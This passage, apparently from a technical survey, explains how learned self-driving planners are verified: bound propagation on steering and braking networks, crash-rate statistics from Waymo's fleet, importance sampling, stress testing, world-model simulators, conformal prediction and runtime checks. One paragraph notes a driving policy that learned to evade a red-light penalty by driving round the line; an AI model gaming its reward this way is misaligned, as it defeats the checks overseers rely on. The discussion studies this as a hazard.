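A proof also needs a precisely defined set of inputs. For a planner that works from an object list, engineers can define such a set, for example a cyclist 39 to 41 metres ahead and an oncoming car at any speed up to 15 metres per second. But the proof then doesn't cover the perception software that produced the list. If the policy starts from camera images, the set would have to contain every image the camera could record in those situations, in any light and weather, and nobody can write that set as a formula.

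Researchers often let every pixel vary independently by a small amount instead. The resulting set of images is simple to define but poorly represents what happens on a road. Small variations cover only changes that people would barely notice. If the range is wide enough to turn day into night, it also includes images that no camera could form, and a policy's behaviour on those images is irrelevant to its safety.

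One alternative is to compute the images from a model of the scene. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) calculates lower and upper bounds for every pixel as a camera moves through a reconstructed three-dimensional scene, for example 10 centimetres sideways. It can handle scenes made of more than 750,000 coloured blobs. The bounds cover camera movement within one reconstructed scene and don't extend to streets that haven't been reconstructed.

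Another way to verify a vision-based policy is to train a generative model to produce the camera images and verify the policy together with this model. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out that the model must be rich enough to capture what the camera records and small enough for a verifier to analyse. The guarantee applies to the real car only to the extent that the generated images match what its camera would record.

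### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) chose a much smaller set of images, which let them verify steering networks with up to 101,888 ReLUs. They worked in the CARLA simulator on two roads, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in fog, night and low sun as well. Each network learned from a larger one, and they used DAgger to train both, so the training included recoveries from the networks' own mistakes.

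At regular points along the road, the researchers recorded two images from exactly the same camera position, one clear and one degraded. They then defined all the blends between them:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The whole set depends on one number, the strength s, instead of on thousands of independent pixels. CROWN computed bounds on how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. To tighten these bounds, the researchers divided the range of s into 16 parts and analysed each separately.

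They also needed a limit on acceptable steering errors. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the simulated car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side. For a car with wheelbase L travelling at speed v, a small constant steering error Δδ produces a sideways offset after T seconds of about

v²TΔδ·T/(2L) = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

The car travels at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph) and has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres. The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, so the largest tolerable error is about 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. They averaged the steering deviation over the route and counted a network as verified if the average stayed within this tolerance for every choice of strengths, even if the strength varied between points. On the arterial road, trying ten strengths at each of the 133 points would mean 10¹³³ combinations, all of which the calculation covered in a few minutes.

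The table compares the results with simulated laps in which each condition was at full strength.

| Road and training conditions | ReLUs | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 5,152 | stayed in lane, verified | left lane, not verified | left lane, not verified |
| Highway, all four | 15,456 | stayed in lane, verified | stayed in lane, verified | stayed in lane, verified |
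| Arterial, clear only | 50,944 | left lane, not verified | left lane, not verified | left lane, not verified |
| Arterial, all four | 101,888 | stayed in lane, not verified | stayed in lane, not verified | stayed in lane, verified |

The calculation and the laps agree in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the network drove safely but failed the check. Loose bounds did not cause these failures, because the researchers found combinations of fog strengths along the road that pushed the network's average steering error to about 1.2 times the tolerance. But these combinations require a separate strength at every point on the road, chosen so that all the errors add up in the same direction. Real fog is patchy, but it is very unlikely to form that pattern.

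The arterial network trained only in clear conditions had an average steering error of 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it in both. The error was largest at intermediate strengths, peaking at 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at a strength of 0.41 and at 1.87 times the tolerance in low sun at a strength of 0.60.

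Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the network left its lane in both conditions. The laps don't support that explanation, because the car drove them at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance. Nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths. The peaks show that a network can respond more strongly to a half-degraded image than to a fully degraded one, which is a good reason to check the whole range. The lane departures at full strength suggest that average error is an incomplete measure of safety.

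The average can hide a dangerous swerve. The points on the arterial road are 1.6 seconds of driving apart. If the network made a steering error ten times the tolerance at one point and held it until the next, the car would end up about 5 metres to the side. Averaged over 133 points, this error would be less than 8% of the tolerance. The researchers first tried checking the worst single image instead, but that rejected networks that drove without trouble. They therefore proved a limit on the average steering error over a route, which does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

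A blended image may also differ from real fog of intermediate density. Fog removes light exponentially with distance. Suppose that in full fog a nearby object keeps 90% of its light and a distant one keeps 10%. In fog half as dense, they keep about 95% and 32%. Matching those levels requires a blend strength s of about 0.5 for the near object and 0.76 for the far one, so no single s reproduces the whole image. The researchers tried a physical formula for fog but abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the computed fog than to the simulator's. They left out rain because the simulator draws it at random.

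All of this took place in simulation, at a constant 20 mph, with a network that controlled only the steering. The researchers fitted the 1.85-second limit to the steering errors at which cars on the highway began to leave their lane, then used it unchanged on the arterial road. Other limits within a range of a factor of 1.7 give the same highway results, but part of the agreement on the highway comes from fitting the limit to that road.

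### Bounds that widen as the car drives

The steering study analysed each image separately, but to prove that a car never hits anything, engineers need its reachable set, meaning all the states it can get into from given starting states under given disturbances. The network's output determines the car's next state, which determines the network's next input.

Like the driving errors that compound in imitation learning, errors in the analysis can grow from step to step. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it back by half its distance. The distance x changes to

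x′ = x − 0.5x.

The true range halves at every step, starting with a drop from ±1 to ±0.5 metres. An analysis that bounds the position x and the correction separately adds the ±0.5 metre range of the correction to the ±1 metre range of x, which gives a new range of ±1.5 metres. After ten steps, the real car is within a millimetre of the centre, but the computed range is ±58 metres, which is too wide to prove that the controller is safe, even though it is.

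As with the two ReLUs, the analysis can fix this by keeping both terms as functions of x, which lets it subtract them and get 0.5x. With a neural controller and a car that doesn't respond linearly, only part of the error cancels, so the bounds still widen. Engineers can preserve more of the connections between terms by analysing several steps together, but the formula then contains a copy of the network for every step.

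*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines both ideas in a tool called CLIPPER, which treats the whole drive as one large network and can split the set of states at any moment, not only at the start. CLIPPER completed 10 of 12 standard problems, and the next best tool completed 8. It verified an adaptive cruise controller over 50 steps in half a second, while the other tools that succeeded took between 10 and 111 seconds. It reached no conclusion for a quadcopter described by 12 numbers or for a docking spacecraft. The researchers still call scalability the central obstacle, because current tools do not handle the network sizes and complicated motion of practical autonomous systems.

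### Random numbers in the planner

A generative planner also takes as input the random numbers it starts from. An engineer might want to prove that the car never hits a barrel in the middle of the road, whatever those numbers are. This can't be proved for a diffusion planner that sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right, because some starting numbers make the car hit the barrel.

Proofs are hard because, in a fixed scene, the trajectory changes continuously with the starting noise. Some starting values lead to the left of the barrel and others to the right, so some in between must lead straight into it. In the simple barrel example, if the sampler adds no further noise, a sample that starts at exactly 0 gets an estimate of 0 at every denoising step and stays in the middle. Such starts can be extremely rare, but a better verifier cannot remove them. Engineers can instead try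 to bound the probability of a collision, or add a separate component that rejects bad trajectories and include it in the proof.

Bound propagation also needs limits on the noise, but the noise is drawn from a bell curve, which has no limits. Diffusion Planner starts each plan from 3,520 random numbers, and in about one plan in five, at least one of them falls outside the range from −4 to 4. Engineers could discard values outside that range, but the proof would still have to cover every combination of 3,520 numbers within it.

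Token-based planners don't have the continuity problem, because they choose between separate options and can give some of them a probability of exactly zero. But the number of possible token strings grows exponentially with the number of steps. A planner that samples from the five most probable tokens at each of 16 steps can produce 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, strings for one vehicle in one scene.

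Diffusion also makes the formula longer. Diffusion Planner runs its network ten times to produce one plan. If it replans ten times a second, 8 seconds of driving depend on a chain of 800 runs, and the bounds can widen in each run. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had this problem with robot arms in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. Large image-processing networks and large denoising networks both made the bounds too loose to be useful, so the researchers replaced the denoising network with a small one and propagated sets only through the small network. Their final guarantee on how much the arm's commands change when the camera moves is statistical.

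### Proving that the car follows the plan

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) verify a small neural controller instead of the large generative planner. Their method, SaGe-MP, takes a finished trajectory from the planner and proves that the controller can follow it safely. The controller has at most 100 neurons, and in several experiments it had two layers of eight.

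The method has four steps:

1. Draw a trajectory from the planner and keep it fixed.
2. Let the controller steer along it, using only the differences between the current state and the next few points of the trajectory.
3. Use CROWN-type bounds to compute a box for each moment that contains every state the vehicle could be in, for all starting states in a given set and all disturbances up to a given size.
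4. Accept the trajectory if no box touches an obstacle and the last box lies inside the goal.

The accepted trajectories form a library. During driving, the planner proposes a new trajectory, and the vehicle follows the most similar one in the library. The library preserves some of the planner's variety because it includes trajectories on both sides of an obstacle.

The planner can have millions of parameters, or even be a commercial vision-language model, because the proof treats its output as a fixed list of points. Nath and colleagues tested this with a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid an obstacle, using 126 trajectories from a diffusion planner. The share of safe flights was 78.5% when the quadcopter executed the planned motions directly and 94.4% when the small controller followed the trajectories. For the trajectories that passed the check, the researchers proved safety for every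 starting state in the set.

They also showed why the controller has to be small. When they analysed a planner with 756 neurons directly, the computed boxes grew without limit, although the simulated vehicle stayed close to its path. The size of network that a verifier can handle also depends on what it has to check. The steering study handled more than 100,000 ReLUs, but Ghalan and colleagues varied a single number and ran each network once. In a drive of 100 steps, uncertain starting states and disturbances pass through the network 100 times.

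In another test, a million random simulations of a 100-step flight produced only seven collisions. The computed boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected that trajectory at once. An overlap alone doesn't prove that a collision can happen, because the boxes are larger than the true reachable set. The check therefore errs towards rejecting safe trajectories rather than accepting dangerous ones.

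For the car behind the cyclist, such a proof could show that the car stays within, say, 20 centimetres of a particular passing trajectory despite wind and an imprecise starting position. It would not show that passing was a good idea. The obstacles in the experiments stood still in known positions, but an oncoming driver can accelerate, so engineers would have to add a limit on what that driver may do, as in the proofs for rule-based controllers. Like those proofs, this one assumes a correct model of the vehicle and accurate measurements.

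The planner remains unverified. If it proposes a trajectory unlike any in the library, the vehicle follows the nearest verified one, which may not suit the situation. Computing the boxes took from about one minute to 36 minutes, too long to repeat for each new plan on the road. Checking existing boxes against new obstacles took about 0.12 seconds in one test. The researchers tested the method on simulated vehicles and a small wheeled robot, but not on cars.

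### The largest driving networks verified in closed loop

The most demanding closed-loop proofs for driving so far concern emergency braking as a car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second network, with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, decides how hard to brake. Both run 20 times a second for up to 11.9 seconds. The starting distance ranges from 0 to 60 metres and the starting speed from 0 to 30 metres per second. The researchers divide this range of starting conditions into a grid of 10,000 cells.

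In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Cai, Fan and Bak replaced the camera with a generative model and combined several steps of driving into one larger network. For greyscale images, they could neither prove safety nor find a collision in 38% of the cells into which the starting states were divided. Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell in their 2026 study of generated camera images. They proved that the car always stops in time from 6,536 cells and found a collision from each of the other 3,464. Most of those collisions were unavoidable, because the car cannot stop in time from about 32% of the starting states even with full braking from the first moment.

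The proof took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. More than half of the verified cells depended on working backwards from a collision. The researchers computed which states could still lead to one and showed that the car could not be in any of them partway through the drive, so the forward bounds had fewer steps in which to widen.

For colour images, the researchers trained a new generative model with about 29,000 parameters, in which the sun's height can vary from 0 to 90 degrees. They used a distance network with 98,000 parameters. After 550 hours, they had verified 4,677 cells and found collisions starting in another 3,498. The remaining 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them. The result applies to the generated images and has not been proved for images from the simulator's camera or a real one. The researchers also do not claim that their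 bounds account for every rounding error.

They also tried a larger distance network with attention layers and 1.73 million parameters. Its average error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the smaller network, which made it better for driving. But in about ten hours of computing, they verified only 10 cells with the larger network, compared with 120 with the smaller one. KE:SAI's diffusion planner has 68 million parameters, about 40 times as many as the larger network, and must also steer and respond to traffic.

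## What road miles and simulation can show

When nobody can prove that a driving policy avoids collisions, developers can test it on the road and count the collisions. The count includes the effects of perception errors and worn brakes, which a proof about the planner leaves out. But serious crashes are so rare that estimating their rate this way takes a very long time. Developers therefore do most of their testing in simulation, where the results also depend on how well the simulator matches the road.

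### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has a constant rate of λ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate after n miles rises from 3/n to 4.74/n, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

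Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers usually takes much longer, because the difference has to stand out from chance. Suppose human drivers would have N deaths over some distance and the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A. The fleet then expects (1 − A)N deaths, and chance typically moves that count up or down by about its square root. A test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs the difference, AN, to be about 2.49 times that square root. This gives

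N = 2.49² × (1 − A)/A².

For a 20% improvement, N is 124 deaths, which human drivers reach in about 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars. Large improvements take fewer miles to detect. The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths, but an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles for an 80% improvement.

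Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, detecting a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also warn that the human death rate, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, changes over time, so a fleet that matches human drivers in one decade could be less safe than they are in the next.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives its crash rates per million miles.

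| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. These counts include crashes in which another driver ran into the Waymo.

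Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the figure of one crash in 200 miles would make human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

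An estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The 32% figure is national, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

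Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its category of serious injury or death contains about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so luck alone does not explain the difference. But Waymo counts a crash in this category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity. If three such crashes were missing for lack of a report, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

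At least one fatal crash has involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed an occupant of one of them. One of the struck cars then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so it includes this one even though the Waymo did nothing wrong. The 275-million-mile calculation therefore no longer applies, and the fleet would need at least 435 million miles to show a fatal crash rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles.

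A small sample can also make a fleet look safer than it is. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, because it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

### Which human drivers to compare with

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing automated vehicles' crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and discarded about a quarter, for example because a person was driving. They judged that "a reasonable person"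 would or might have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which covered about 50 million miles in the period, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and their injury crash rate was 81% lower. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, which was calculated using a different method. The study is not completely independent because its mileage data comes from Waymo. No other operator publishes enough mileage data for a similar calculation.

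The results also varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements are subjective and say reading every description will become impossible as the fleets grow.

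Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued in July 2026 that professional drivers are a better standard. They counted 3 Waymo crashes with deaths or serious injuries across the country and 16 for New York's for-hire vehicles, and concluded that Waymo's rate per mile was 1.5 times as high. They have since retracted this analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on the report by Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

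The conclusion was fragile even before the retraction, because one of the three crashes was the collision at the red light, and without it the ratio would have been 1.0. The objection to the benchmark is still reasonable, because a robotaxi replaces a ride with a driver who is usually sober, and a fleet that is safer than the average driver might not be safer than that one. Waymo says it cannot make the comparison because there are no public data on how many miles sober drivers, or taxi drivers, cover. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used newer cars as a second benchmark. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for those from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

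### What an average hides

A policy might have a fault that causes a serious crash whenever an oncoming car accelerates round a bend while the ego vehicle is passing a cyclist. If this situation arises once in 100 million miles, the fault adds 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. The fleet's total would still be far below the human rate of 0.21, even though the policy fails every time the situation arises. If the company expands to hilly countryside where the situation arises once in 2 million miles, the same fault adds 0.5 serious crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate.

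A fault that appears only sometimes is harder to rule out. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles comes up about 27 times in 271 million miles. If a fleet handles all 27 safely, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is still about 10%. The average therefore describes only the mix of situations the fleet has met. For Waymo, that mix excludes freeways and contains hardly any snow. Analysts also caution that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

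The total also combines many software versions. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. The total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the second quarter. At that rate, a version that every car uses for six weeks would cover about 25 million miles. Human drivers would have about 94 injury crashes over that distance, so a large increase in injuries would soon be visible. But they would have only about 5 serious crashes and, at the 2013 national rate, 0.25 deaths.

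A new version has no driverless miles on the day it is released. Its predecessor's record is relevant only if the new version behaves at least as well in the situations that matter, and retraining a neural planner can change its response to any of them. Waymo tests each candidate before release and uses the crash record only afterward, to check whether that approval process works.

### Making rare events common

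Scenario-based testing can skip the uneventful miles. Engineers put the policy directly into representative or dangerous situations, as *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes it. For the cyclist scene, they might combine 11 distances to the oncoming car, 6 speeds and 5 sizes of swerve, which makes 330 simulations. If 33 of them end in a crash, the engineers have 33 failures to study, but the 10% is not an estimate of the crash rate on the road, because many of the combinations hardly ever occur there.

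Importance sampling recovers the rate. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour more common than it really is, and each crash then counts for less in the same proportion. If P(x) is the real probability of a course of events x and q(x) is its probability in the test, a crash in x has the weight

W(x) = P(x)/q(x),

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes, divided by the number of tests.

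Suppose one oncoming driver in 10,000 accelerates sharply, and the ego vehicle crashes in 10% of those encounters and in no others. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 encounters. Measuring it to within 30%, with 95% confidence, takes about 43 crashes, or 4.3 million ordinary simulations. If half of the simulated drivers accelerate sharply instead, each crash is given a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the change. 1,000 tests will then produce about 50 crashes, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, again one in 100,000. About 800 tests are enough for the same precision.

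The method works only if the test can produce every kind of crash that could really happen. If cyclists who swerve cause as many crashes as drivers who accelerate, and the simulated cyclists never swerve, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the results will show no sign of the error. The estimate also depends on knowing how often each behavior occurs on real roads. If the test assumes that one driver in 10,000 accelerates sharply and the real figure is two, the true rate is again twice the estimate.

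#### Searching for crashes

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating how often they occur. A reinforcement learning program controls the other road users or the sensor noise. It receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each unlikely action, so it searches for the most probable way to make the policy fail. If disturbances follow a bell curve, for example, two swerves of 1.5 standard deviations each are about nine times as probable as one swerve of 3 standard deviations and one of zero. If both pairs cause a crash, the program receives a higher total reward for the first. A successful search gives engineers a specific failure to repair, but a search that finds nothing may have been too short or covered the wrong scenarios.

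Without the penalty, the search can produce attacks that have little to do with traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a program to cause crashes by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to an automated car. In one result, three vehicles worked together to box the car in. An ordinary learning algorithm had failed at the task because almost every moment of driving is harmless, which left it very little to learn from. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the harmless moments, 99.3% of all time steps, and joins the remaining ones together.

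One study used importance sampling to estimate crash rates in simulation. Most simulated vehicles drove as in recordings of real traffic, but at critical moments one of them made a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. On a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of these 400-metre drives, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. Once the results were weighted to correct for the added danger, the estimated crash rate agreed with the one from ordinary simulated traffic within their margins of error. The method needed about 91,000 drives on average to reach the chosen precision, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic.

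Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, running open-source driving software, on two test tracks, and inserted virtual vehicles into what it perceived. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that they would have needed more than 20 million on each with ordinary traffic.

One of their experiments shows that learned tests can underestimate the crash rate. This happened when the program collected its training data with the policy it was currently learning. The team noticed the error because it had also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic and could compare the results. Those drives were simulated too, so the comparison validates the shortcut but not the simulator. The simulations also vary only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving out factors such as weather.

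### Simulators that generate what the sensors record

A policy that works from camera images needs a simulator that produces images. Simulators such as AlpaSim rely on reconstructions of recorded streets, but purely reconstructed images degrade when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route. A generative world model instead predicts the next sensor readings from the previous ones and the car's latest action. The policy reacts to those readings, and the cycle repeats.

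Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February. Its engineers adapted Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout and other road users, or describe in words a change such as snow or nightfall. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a lorry facing the wrong way.

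The simulator can also replay a real drive with a different decision. If a Waymo waited behind the cyclist, engineers can make it pass instead and see what follows. But the recording doesn't show how the oncoming driver would have responded or what was around the bend. The model fills in plausible details for both, and the test result may depend on those details.

Waymo calls the output hyper-realistic, but its announcement contains no measurements of realism. Developers can measure several kinds. For appearance, they commonly run real and generated images through a neural network and compare the statistics of its outputs. For a single quantity with mean m and standard deviation s, one widely used measure, the Fréchet distance, is

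(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where 1 stands for the real data and 2 for the generated data.

Such scores barely reflect rare events. Suppose most oncoming drivers' accelerations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, and one driver in 10,000 averages 3. If the simulator leaves out that driver, who was involved in every crash in the importance sampling example, the distance is about one millionth, practically indistinguishable from a perfect match.

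More useful tests compare the effects on driving. Engineers can recreate a real drive and check whether the perception software detects the same objects in the generated images, and whether the planner brakes at the same moment. To test how simulated vehicles behave, they can compare how often simulated and real vehicles have near misses. Agreement is good evidence that the simulation is accurate in the kinds of situation compared, but weaker evidence that it is accurate in a tornado, because there are hardly any real drives for comparison. Guan and colleagues list the validation of world models among the field's open problems.

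### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a network's predictions that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, however the network works. Suppose a network predicts where an oncoming car will be in 3 seconds. Engineers take 99 recorded encounters that the network was not trained on, measure its error in each and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 4 metres, they draw a circle with a 4-metre radius around each new prediction. The car then has at least a 95% chance of ending up inside the circle.

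The proof assumes only that every order of the 100 errors, the 99 old ones and the new one, is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it is among the 95 smallest is 95%, and ties can only raise it. In general, with n recorded cases and an accepted failure rate of α, the margin is the recorded error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, though the margin will be large.

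The probability is an average over all encounters. If 8% of them are on bends, the circle could contain the car 99% of the time on straight roads and only 50% of the time on bends, and the average would still be 95%. A planner that makes ten predictions a second with 95% coverage is wrong once every two seconds on average. Stricter guarantees need more data, because the rank cannot exceed n. For a failure rate of one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 exchangeable cases.

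Exchangeability is hard to maintain in traffic. Successive moments of one drive resemble each other, so 1,000 images from one afternoon can't be treated as 1,000 separate cases. A new city or a snowfall makes new errors systematically different from old ones. A change in the policy's behavior can also break exchangeability. If engineers collected the errors while the ego vehicle stayed behind cyclists, and it now uses the predictions to pass cyclists, oncoming drivers will react to a car in their lane, which they never had to do in the recordings. To restore the guarantee, engineers have to collect new cases with the policy they intend to use, and do so again whenever it changes. Some versions of the method adjust the margin during driving, but only after errors occur.

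### When one learned system judges another

Waymo simulates too many drives for people to watch them all, so it uses a learned critic, a separate model that detects undesirable driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. The critic is used both in simulation and on the road, and it passes the most complex cases to engineers. Waymo writes that without a good critic, the driving system risks evaluating itself.

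A separate critic doesn't remove that risk if it has learned from the same data. Suppose almost no recording shows a cyclist turning left just as a car pulls out to pass. The driving policy doesn't predict the turn, the simulator rarely generates it, and the critic has no examples that mark pulling out as a mistake, so none of the three reveals the mistake. If the policy mishandles 1% of situations and the critic independently misses 1% of mistakes, one situation in 10,000 goes wrong undetected. If the critic misses every mistake the policy makes, the rate is one in 100.

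The problem gets worse when the critic also supplies the reward for training. The policy then learns to do whatever the critic rates highly, even when the rating is wrong, much as the policy in the Tartu simulator learned to avoid the red-light penalty by driving round the line. Its scores rise but become less informative. Engineers can reduce this effect by evaluating the policy with a second critic that was trained on different data and not used to train the policy.

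To avoid this circularity, engineers need observations that do not come from any of the learned models. People can review a random sample of drives, including many that the critic approved, without seeing its output. Engineers can drive the car past a dummy cyclist on a test track and compare the result with the simulator's prediction. They can also run the critic on failures that people have confirmed and count how many it misses. By the same rule of three, they need about 300 examples of a certain type of failure without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the critic misses fewer than 1% of that type.

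The strongest check on a simulator is to compare its forecasts with real crashes. Before a release, the simulator could be used to predict how many injury crashes of each type the fleet will have over its next 25 million miles. At the average rate so far, the fleet would have about eight front-to-rear injury crashes and one or two at intersections. Airbag deployments and police reports would provide evidence that does not depend on the simulator or the critic. Within weeks, the comparison could reveal that a simulator gets common crashes badly wrong, but not that it gets deaths wrong. It also comes too late to inform the decision to release the software, because the first real results require exposing passengers and other road users to it.

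## Runtime checks around a learned planner

If nobody can prove that a learned planner is safe, engineers can place a simpler component, the runtime check, between the planner and the vehicle's controls, and try to verify that instead. The planner proposes a trajectory, and the check accepts, corrects or replaces it. The planner can then be arbitrarily large and opaque, as long as the check catches every dangerous trajectory and always has a safer alternative.

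*SafetyNet* (2021) is an early example of a runtime check on a learned planner for cars. It tests each trajectory from the planner for physical feasibility, legality and the likelihood of a collision. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, SafetyNet generates a set of trajectories along the lane, tests those too, and picks the one most similar to the rejected trajectory from those that pass. The collision test uses predicted positions of other road users, so a driver who does something unexpected can still hit a car whose plan passed. Set-based online verification instead checks the plan against everything that other road users could legally do.

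### One control cycle

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried such checks on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, later combined them with a fallback manoeuvre that is always ready. Each cycle has five steps:

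1. The planner proposes a trajectory, usually one that suits the most likely behaviour of other road users.
2. The check computes their predicted occupancy, meaning every place that each of them could legally reach at each future moment.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which the car could still avoid all those places, and discards the rest of the trajectory.
4. From that moment, it plans a fallback, by braking or swerving, that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
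5. If it finds a fallback, the car starts on the proposed trajectory and keeps the fallback ready. If not, the car continues with the trajectory and fallback from the previous cycle.

In the cyclist scene, the ego vehicle is about to pull out, and the oncoming car is 180 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second. If the oncoming car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, or accelerate at 3 up to a speed limit of 20 metres per second, it will have travelled between 14 and 56 metres three seconds later. The ego vehicle covers 45 metres while passing, which leaves a gap of at least 79 metres. The check therefore accepts the whole pass, as long as the cyclist rides straight on.

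With a gap of only 95 metres, the whole pass fails the check. The car may still move out for half a second, because from there it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, match the cyclist's speed while almost 4 metres behind, and pull back in. If the next cycle finds no new fallback, the car brakes and pulls back in behind the cyclist.

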